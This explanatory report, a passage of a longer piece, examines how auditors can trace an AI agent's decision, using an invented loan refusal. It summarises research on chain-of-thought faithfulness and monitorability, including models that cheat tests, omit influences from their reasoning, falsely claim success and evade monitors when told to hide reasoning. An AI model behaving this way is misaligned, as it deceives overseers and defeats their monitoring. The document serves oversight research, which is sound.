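The researchers also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method uses secret keys to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That is too low to assign blame confidently. The method also works only if the operator set it up before the run. For the loan, it might show which of several agents wrote "unstable employment", but it couldn't show whether the agent had followed the referral rule.

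Nobody has yet tested the whole framework on one deployed system. Nian and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their reliance on open-source projects and the lack of guidance on how good each measure needs to be. They also accept that full records can conflict with privacy law, which often requires companies to keep as little personal data as possible.

### Finding the step that failed

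Even with a complete trace, an auditor has to find where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution and mostly study it in teams of agents that returned a wrong answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method finds that step. Agent accuracy is how often it identifies the agent that took it, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

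Much of this work builds on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Human experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, and needed several rounds of discussion to agree. In the original experiments, language models looked for the error by judging the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the part of the log to search.

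In October 2026, EMFA, a method that models how errors spread between agents, had the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which introduced EMFA, still found markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method tested. EMFA was also worse at naming the agent in some of the longer logs, possibly because it detects only certain patterns of failure. Models are therefore better at naming the agent than at finding the step, but naming the agent is useless in the loan case, which involves only one agent.

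*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures with known causes and so doesn't rely on experts' opinions. Each failure was made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in this benchmark, some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

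*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations. It found that models perform well if researchers sample their answers many times and compare the results with a range of expert views. In the loan case, a single label can mislead because an auditor could reasonably blame the refusal, the employer lookup that prompted it, or an earlier summary that dropped the referral rule. The choice depends partly on what the auditor thinks the agent should have noticed.

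### Connecting claims to evidence

Auditors often start from a claim and want to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that arranges a trace to help them find out. Its lowest layer is an unaltered copy of the session's records, which a program extracts by fixed rules. A language model then groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspection or validation. It also draws six kinds of labelled links between them, including "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

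In one of two case studies, OpenAI's Codex agent added a function to a Python library. At the end, the agent reported a single passing test run. The graph showed that the first version had passed its tests before the agent checked how it handled missing data, and that the agent then wrote a fix and a separate test for that case. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers work faster or catch more errors with the graph. They warn that the links are a model's interpretation and may be wrong, so the interface keeps the original records available.

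For the loan, such a graph would link "high debt" to the calculated ratio and "unstable employment" to the employer record. Both links would be accurate even if the deadline actually caused the refusal, because "supports" means only that the evidence justifies the claim.

Organising records makes them easier to use. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop trading strategies, gave a language model 44 run records and asked it to locate specific pieces of evidence. The model found all of them when the files were arranged by stage and linked, 43.2% when the same files were not arranged this way, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. The researchers could replay the decision in all 44 cases with the organised records, but in none with either of the other two sets.

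### Why an identical rerun can differ

Running the loan agent again with the same input may produce a different decision. The most familiar reason is sampling. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

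*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why a replay often doesn't reproduce the original output, even with the temperature set to zero. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but if "decline" and "refer" are almost equally probable, they can change which word the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that word. Some current models also don't let users set the temperature.

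The applicant's credit report will be different a month after the original run, and the provider may have updated the model without changing its name. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

One solution is to record everything that came from outside the agent's code, then run the code again and give it the stored answer whenever it calls the model or a tool. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives the conditions for this to work. The code and starting state must be the same, the code must behave predictably given the same inputs, and the recording must include every outside result that affected the run. The replay software must also check that each request matches the recorded one before returning the answer. The model doesn't have to be predictable, because it isn't run again.

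Replaying the loan agent's refusal would not show why the model chose it, because playback takes the refusal straight from the recording. Playback is useful for testing the surrounding software, for example to see whether it removed the referral rule from the prompt. It can also answer some hypothetical questions. The lender could test a new check that blocks any automatic refusal between 40% and 43%, but only up to the point where the model would have to respond to being blocked. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) sets the same limit, and counts a replay only if the recording contains everything the alternative path depends on.

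To study the model's choice, the auditor has to run the model again. An operator with its own copy of the model can remove much of the variation by processing one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that determines the random choices. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a local model run this way reproduced its output exactly. For hosted models, it reports how often the rerun takes the same action as the original and does not guarantee an exact match. Both approaches need the full inputs, which tracing standards leave out by default for privacy. *Chronicle* (2026) warns that recordings of prompts and tool arguments may contain secrets or personal data.

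### Rerunning the loan without the deadline

Suppose the auditor has the complete input from just before the refusal, including tool results, and the same version of the model. The auditor runs the model 200 times on the original input and 200 times on a copy without the deadline. In this invented example, the agent declines 124 times with the deadline (62%) and 38 times without it (19%). The difference is 43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34 to 52, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

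The unchanged runs alone show that the agent would have referred the same applicant 38% of the time, which the lender should want to know whatever the cause. If only 2% of these runs had ended in refusal, the auditor would have to consider whether the original refusal was a rare outcome or the reconstructed input was missing something important.

The comparison shows that the deadline makes a refusal more likely in this situation. It doesn't show that the deadline caused the original refusal, because the agent sometimes refuses without it, but it does limit the probability that it did. If each run's random draws are fixed, there is a definite answer to what the agent would have done in that run without the deadline. Out of 100 runs with the deadline, 62 end in refusal. Without the deadline, only 19 in 100 do, so at most 19 of those 62 would still have ended in refusal. The other 43 or more,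 at least 69% of the 62, depended on the deadline. The probability that the original refusal depended on it is therefore between 69% and 100%, leaving aside the sampling error in the two rates.

An auditor can conclude much less about an individual case when the effect is small. If changing the employer's address lowered the refusal rate from 62% to 59%, then by the same reasoning the probability that the address mattered for this applicant would be anywhere between 5% and 66%. The auditor would also need about 4,200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

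How the auditor removes the deadline also affects the result. Deleting a sentence shortens the prompt and may shift the model's attention to the remaining text, so a careful auditor would also try replacing the deadline with a distant one and, for comparison, deleting an unrelated sentence. Where the rerun starts also matters. If the agent had already written "only an hour left" in its notes, that note would still influence it after the deadline was deleted from the instructions, and the test would underestimate the deadline's effect. Starting from the beginning of the run avoids this, but the agent may then make tool calls that the recording doesn't cover, and the auditor would have to make up the results.

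## Does an agent's written reasoning show how it decided?

A note such as "only an hour left" can influence the loan agent's later steps, so it can help cause the decision as well as describe it. Other sentences in the same notes may have no effect, and the factor that did most to determine the decision may not appear. Written reasoning is most informative when the agent could not have reached its decision without it, but even then it can omit something that changed the result. An auditor can use it to find causes worth testing, but can't treat it as a full account of how the agent decided.

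### Working memory and justification

On hard tasks, a model has to write out some of its reasoning because it uses the chain of thought as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though changes in training could weaken this tendency. People can usually follow the text because models learn from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary senses.

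The way developers train reasoning models also helps. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this training rewards a good final answer and doesn't punish the model for what it writes before it. Training on replies, by contrast, favours text that looks helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues warn that this pressure can also affect the chain of thought, since largely the same weights produce both. The loan agent's recorded reason for its refusal counts as a reply, because the agent wrote it for other people to read.

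A chain of thought can also justify an answer that the network had already reached. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can come before an answer in the text without causing it. The loan agent's stated reason may even have come after its decision. In many tool-call formats, the name of the tool precedes its inputs, so if the agent passed "high debt and unstable employment" as an input to the `decline_application` tool, it wrote the decision before the reason. Each token depends only on earlier text, so those five words can't have caused the refusal. They could still be accurate, just as a person can decide in an instant and then correctly report why.

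Researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for later experiments. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as example questions whose correct answers were all in the same position. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay sceptical of the wider conclusions, explains that if the feature changes the answer and never appears in the reasoning, the model can't have reached its answer only through what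 it wrote.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting that reasoning short. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question. They cut each sample off after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stayed the same however early they cut, the removed sentences had made no difference to it.

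The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without any reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed working memory far less for the science. That need doesn't fully explain the results, though, because on a set of logic questions, reasoning barely improved accuracy yet influenced the answers more than on any other task except algebra.

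The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so the written number clearly caused the answer. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation that more tokens allow doesn't by itself explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the phrasing carrying hidden information.

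Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could do more of them without reasoning. These models are now old, but the test is still useful. An auditor could cut the loan agent's reasoning after each sentence and see how often a refusal follows. If 95% of runs end in refusal with no reasoning, the text can't explain much about the choice. If the rate climbs from 10% to 90% as more of the text is included, something in the text affects the decision. Neither result would show whether the text leaves out other factors that influenced the decision.

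### Influences missing from the text

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether reasoning models leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it.

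Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Any short text must leave out parts of a computation spread across a whole network. They applied other measures of faithfulness to the reasoning that the hint test had flagged, and in some models more than half of it passed. The objection is fair about the word "faithful", but it does little to help the loan applicant. If the employer's address changed the decision, an explanation that accurately describes the debt but omits the address hides the most important fact.

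*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in plain questions, without an artificial influence such as a planted hint. The researchers gave 15 models from 2025 or earlier, plus a pretrained model for comparison, 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning correctly from the hemispheres. When the researchers reversed the question, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another, and answered "no" again in 126 of 200 runs.

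The team counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the model was biased towards "yes" or "no" across that whole type of question. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini. The rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. The researchers acknowledge that reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts, although they found signs of the bias inside the network before the reasoning began.

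Each half of such a pair can look sensible by itself, so the contradiction appears only when someone runs the matching case. An auditor who read only one of the Gemini answers would probably see nothing wrong with the argument about continents, and would need the other to notice that the model had changed its standard. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, one debt ratio was likewise argued both ways.

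### Casual details and hidden instructions

Some influences leave much clearer signs in the reasoning than others. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, delivered the same influence in two ways. In one version, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail in passing, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. In the other, it told the model to act on the detail and to hide having done so. A monitor built on GPT-5 then read the reasoning of seven models. It knew which detail to look for, and the researchers counted how often it found the influence when behaviour had in fact shifted:

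| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Instruction to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the answer positions | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 60% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% |

Instructions to hide something were often easier to catch, because the models wrote about them. If researchers test monitoring by ordering a model to conceal its motives, monitoring may therefore look more reliable than it is for ordinary bias. In the loan case, the employer's address is more like a detail mentioned in passing, because nobody has told the agent to use it or hide it.

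The problem got worse when the system prompt told models to base everyday choices on practical factors such as price and timing. The monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%, but the details still changed nearly as many choices. Similarly, a lender that tells its agent to consider only financial factors could get cleaner-looking reasoning with little change in the agent's decisions.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also made the detail harder to use by replacing the plain statement about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. The model had to connect these facts to link the airline to the misconduct. On the everyday choices that allowed this change, detection rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the idea that models write down reasoning they can't do internally, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases. Six links were enough for most models, while the stronger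 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. The monitor could read only a summary of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have affected their results.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, separated two things that earlier work had run together. A model may need written reasoning to solve a problem without needing it to take account of one particular factor. Their measure starts from the rate of an answer with the factor present and the rate without it:

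R = (rate with the factor − rate without it) / rate with the factor

R is the smallest share of those answers that the factor must have influenced. For the deadline in the invented loan reruns, R was 69%. If the reasoning cited the deadline in only 20% of the refusals, it would have left out the deadline's influence in at least 49% of them. The researchers' score is the share of answers whose reasoning cites the factor, divided by R and capped at 1. Here it is 0.29.

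The researchers applied this method to four models with up to 31 billion weights. For a task of diagnosing thyroid conditions, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without reasoning, so it couldn't have been using its reasoning to justify an answer it already had. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, but the model almost never used it as a factor in its written reasoning.

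The patient's sex must have influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning, without being named there. The researchers tested whether the model had instead adjusted for sex at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the sex, and inserted that fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect. The researchers expect that a factor would become visible if the model had to devote enough consecutive steps to it, but they haven't tested this.

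### Sentences that look important

Even when the text contains all the relevant considerations, a reader has to judge which mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured how well a reader can do this. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish from that point 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that rate from just before the step to just after it.

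In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about a mistake it might have made. The first had no effect on the rate, while the second led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences looked equally important, and the difference in their effects was visible only in the reruns.

Important steps, meaning those that changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points, were rare, at 1.8% of all steps in one set of mathematics answers. The researchers asked language models to identify them from the text, and even the best did poorly. They then trained models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained model ranked highest. Between 55% and 60% of those steps were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Obvious mistakes may be easier to spot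 than the idea that solves a problem. The experiment used language models as judges, reasoning from small models and mathematical tasks, so the numbers may not apply to a person reading a loan file.

Du and colleagues applied the same method to a hint test in which a model judged whether people in real anecdotes had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one important step. With a hint about the answer, only 15% did, because the model was almost certain to follow the hint before it wrote anything. Some of those responses mentioned the hint, but this had no effect on the outcome.

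A step can have low importance in this sense and still be necessary. If the loan agent almost always calculates the ratio correctly, the sentence "the ratio is 41%" won't change the probability of a refusal, because the agent was going to write it anyway. The decision may still depend on the number. The measure identifies the points where a run could have gone another way, which an auditor needs to know if the agent sometimes refuses an application and sometimes refers it.

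### Reasoning as a warning sign

Korbak and colleagues, many of whom work at the companies that build these models, argue that chains of thought can expose misconduct even though they are incomplete. Models that cheat on tests have written "Let's hack", and a model deceived by a malicious web page wrote that it was "transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor can act on such a sentence without knowing everything else the network computed. They also argue that the most serious harms probably require long planning, which today's models can't do without writing out their reasoning. They add that harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety on tasks a model could do without written reasoning.

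METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested part of this argument in 2025 by giving models questions that they couldn't realistically answer without a clue. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* states that when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also found that harder-to-use details are easier to detect, although METR's result is much more favourable. The hard part of METR's test was using the clue, whereas the patient's sex in the thyroid test could influence the hard part, the diagnosis, without separate work.

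The broadest evidence for monitoring comes from OpenAI. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), argue that for most practical purposes it isn't necessary to establish faithfulness. They ask instead whether a monitor can correctly predict a given property of an agent's behaviour. To score the monitor they need to know the truth, and they use three kinds of test to get it:

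| Test | How researchers know the truth | Example | Comparable question about the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the input and measure whether behaviour shifts | A prompt with and without the user's own opinion | Did the deadline influence the refusals? |
| Process | The problem has only a few known routes to a solution | A physics problem that requires one of three sets of principles | Did the agent compare the ratio with the policy's limits? |
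| Outcome-property | The output or actions settle the matter | An impossible programming task whose tests nevertheless pass, so the model must have cheated | Did the agent decline a case it should have referred? |

The score is the monitor's true positive rate (how often it flags cases that have the property) multiplied by its true negative rate (how often it leaves the other cases unflagged). A monitor that flags 80% of the refusals that the deadline influenced and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

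Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. If the deadline influenced 5 refusals in 100, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time but would score zero on OpenAI's measure. The measure can also be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For intervention tests, the researchers adjust the true positive rate because they know only the minimum share of cases that the change influenced. Bürger and colleagues call this minimum R.

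OpenAI's researchers compared monitors that were given different parts of a run. Monitors given only the chain of thought did substantially better than those given only the agent's tool calls, tool results and final answer, whose scores were middling. Monitors given everything generally did best. The advantage of reading the chain of thought grew as the monitor reasoned for longer. This evidence suggests that a lender that keeps only the action log discards the material most useful to a monitor.

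Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length, which would have similar ability and be easier to monitor but use more computing power. Two of OpenAI's large training runs didn't noticeably reduce the monitoring scores overall, though the company's later GPT-6 Astra scored lower. Follow-up questions also helped. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The chain of thought it wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the reply. An auditor who questions the loan agent afterwards should therefore try to obtain that reasoning as well as the answer.

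The overall scores average over large differences between tasks. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a task that measures whether a model sides with the user in a moral dispute. Monitorability was also weak on tasks where the tools failed and the model sometimes claimed success anyway, a lie that probably needs no written planning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put OpenAI's average at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On the same measure, their own casual details scored 0.81 for software libraries, but 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for multiple-choice questions and 0.16 for everyday choices. Optimists and sceptics therefore disagree partly about which cases to test. Monitors do well when misconduct takes planning or involves an instruction that the model can mention in its reasoning. They often do badly when a small detail changes the model's judgement, and the loan decision looks more like this kind of case.

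### From a good average to one refusal

A monitor that is usually right can still be poor evidence about a particular case. Suppose the monitor with the 0.72 score flags the disputed refusal as influenced by the deadline. If the deadline influences 10% of all refusals, the monitor correctly flags 8 of every 100 refusals and wrongly flags 9, so this flag has only a 47% chance of being right. If the deadline influences half of all refusals, the chance is 89%. The auditor can't determine from the score how often the deadline influences refusals.

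The auditor also can't verify the monitor's judgement of that one refusal, because rerunning the agent gives only a probability that the deadline mattered. For the same reason, Bürger and colleagues make claims only about collections of responses. *Monitoring Monitorability* notes an exception for behaviour that never occurs without the factor being tested, but the loan agent sometimes refuses without the deadline.

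In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues explain why success on one measure can't stand in for success on the other. In their first case study, models analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found some evidence that the stated analysis reflected what the network computed. But a jury of three OpenAI models couldn't reliably judge whether the analyses were correct, even when given the right answer. For one model's analyses, the jury matched the human verdict 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, all three jury models accepted a plausible explanation of a memory error that couldn't happen.

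In the second case study, a false claim about an expert's opinion led a model to change its answers. A monitor identified all 22 test cases correctly, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning was useful. The researchers also failed to find a specific part of the network that controlled the effect.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should list the links it depends on, and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. An unsupported link rules the claim out, and an assumed one makes it conditional. A lender's list for its loan agent might look like this, with invented results:

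| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the network's computation to the written reasoning | Assumed | Nobody has tested it |
| From the written reasoning to the refusal | Supported | Cutting the reasoning short changes the decision in many runs |
| From the reasoning and refusal to the monitor's verdict | Supported | The monitor catches 80% of influenced cases and clears 90% of the others |

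With these results, the lender could use the monitor to choose which refusals a human should review. It could also tell the applicant that the written reasoning affected the decision in tests. But it could present that reasoning as a true account of how the agent decided only if the first link holds. The experiments with hints, religion and patients' sex give good reasons to test that link before relying on it.

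The auditor needs to check the agent's stated reason, "high debt and unstable employment", separately, since the agent may have written it after making the choice. If the earlier chain of thought mentions the deadline and the stated reason doesn't, the auditor has strong grounds to suspect that the stated reason is incomplete. If both mention only debt and employment, their agreement is weak evidence that the stated reason is complete, because the same model wrote both and the same factor could be missing from each.

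For a single run, the auditor can learn more by applying the method of Du and colleagues to the agent's actual reasoning. Suppose the agent wrote "41% means a referral" and then "but the queue closes in an hour". The auditor restarts the model many times after each sentence. If 12% of runs end in refusal after the first sentence and 81% after the second, then writing the second sentence made this refusal far more likely. This is evidence about the disputed run because the restarts use its text. It would not explain why the agent wrote the second sentence, which may have depended on something it never mentioned. If nearly every restart ends in refusal, even from before the first sentence, the input had largely determined the outcome before the agent wrote anything. The auditor would then have to go back to changing the deadline, the employment record and the address.

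## How much reasoning is still written down, and who can read it?

An auditor can restart the loan agent after each sentence of its reasoning only if the agent wrote some reasoning down and the lender has the text. Newer models can do more without writing anything, and some providers don't share the raw text. A contract or a regulator might make a provider release withheld text if it still exists, but reasoning that the model never wrote down can't be recovered this way.

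### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, it reported a substantial drop in monitorability compared with its earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model's safety tests, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on both models and varied what the monitor could read:

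| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is longer |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra writes so little reasoning. At the same effort setting, its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty, so they often lack the evidence a monitor needs. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on one set of health questions. In those cases, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of the change. Longer reasoning alone would not fix this omission.

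Astra's wording was also sometimes vaguer than Sol's. On impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its cheating as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not treat Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

The higher scores for actions only partly reflect real improvement. Astra did improve on two tests, where its final answers mentioned the planted influence more often. On another, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. Some of the remaining gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In the loan case, better evidence from actions would add little because the log already proves that the agent broke the referral rule.

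OpenAI also tested what Astra could do without reasoning in text. It could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate number, where it could not have moved its reasoning into a tool call or the reply. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. For the loan agent, this ability matters less for a single decision than for problems such as ordering a whole queue of applications before a deadline, which an older agent might have had to work through in text.

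When evaluators told Astra to hide its reasoning, it evaded monitors more often than Sol did, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text. OpenAI released Astra partly because, in other tests, it respected safety and security restrictions more reliably than Sol. The company warned that if future models became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

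Other developers have noticed related problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the three leading American developers had published by mid-October. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but said that the model's reasoning remained legible and informative, with no spontaneous attempts to obscure it. Anthropic raised concerns mainly about Mythos, its most powerful class of models. But Anthropic's scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in more powerful models, so the three companies' reports don't all support the same conclusion.

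### Recurrent depth

One possible reason for writing less is a change in the network's design. In an ordinary language model, the numbers for each token pass through every layer once before the model produces the next token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, works differently:

1. The network turns the text into lists of numbers, as usual.
2. Those numbers pass through a block of layers.
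3. The block's output goes back to the start of the same block and passes through it again, with the same weights.
4. After several loops, the network produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one.

The block may contain all of the network's layers or only some of them. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the resulting depth as:

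effective depth = layers used once + (number of loops × layers in the block)

A model that loops all of its 48 layers four times has an effective depth of 192 with no additional weights. A calculation that was too long for 48 layers may fit into 192, so the model depends less on writing down intermediate results. Looping attracts developers because it lowers costs. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

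A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one token and the next, and that extra computation produces only activations, not text.

Days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth (looped layers) in part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues called the report alarmist. According to Kahn, they said the company had limited looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed the story and denied that Astra's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. The company accepted that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, but said it had not intended this. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* was describing an architectural change that lets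 OpenAI's models think for longer before each token. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has still not categorically confirmed the design, and outsiders do not know how many layers loop or how often.

According to the system card, Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, which means following instructions about what to write there and how. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain this increase, but that statement doesn't cover the other changes, such as the shorter reasoning or the wider range of tasks that Astra can do without any. Pachocki has said more broadly that monitoring may get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

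Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They told Kahn that OpenAI's example could make looping normal and that competitors might take it further, until models reasoned without any readable steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical limits. Such a standard would need a way to measure how much looping is too much.

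Wang and colleagues offer some early evidence. They tested two small models from the Ouro family, made by ByteDance, whose number of loops can be changed after training. The researchers added a user's guess or another relevant fact to each question and scored how well the reasoning revealed its influence, using much the same measure as Bürger and colleagues. When told not to reveal the influence, the smaller model scored lower with eight loops than with its usual four:

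| Type of question | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. The models' success rates stayed similar on most tasks, and changes in those rates did not explain the falls in monitorability. Some examples suggest that the models with more loops treated the user's guess as a check on their own answer, or didn't mention it.

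The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is less controlled because the models were trained differently. Together, the results suggest that adding loops can hide more reasoning on some tasks, but an auditor can't assume a model is opaque just because it has loops. Neither result shows how much looping contributed to the changes in Astra, which is a far more capable model.

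### How training changes the text

Training can also make reasoning less informative, even when the architecture stays the same. During reinforcement learning, developers usually try to hide the chain of thought from the grader, which scores the model's attempts at a task. If the grader marked down every attempt in which the model wrote "I'll skip the referral to save time", the model might learn to follow the referral rule, or it might learn to skip the referral without writing the sentence.

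OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally shown models' reasoning to graders during training. OpenAI found its error with an automated scan of past training, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. A similar error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

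OpenAI concluded that its error probably did little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. It still had doubts about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalised only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average score barely changed. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3%.

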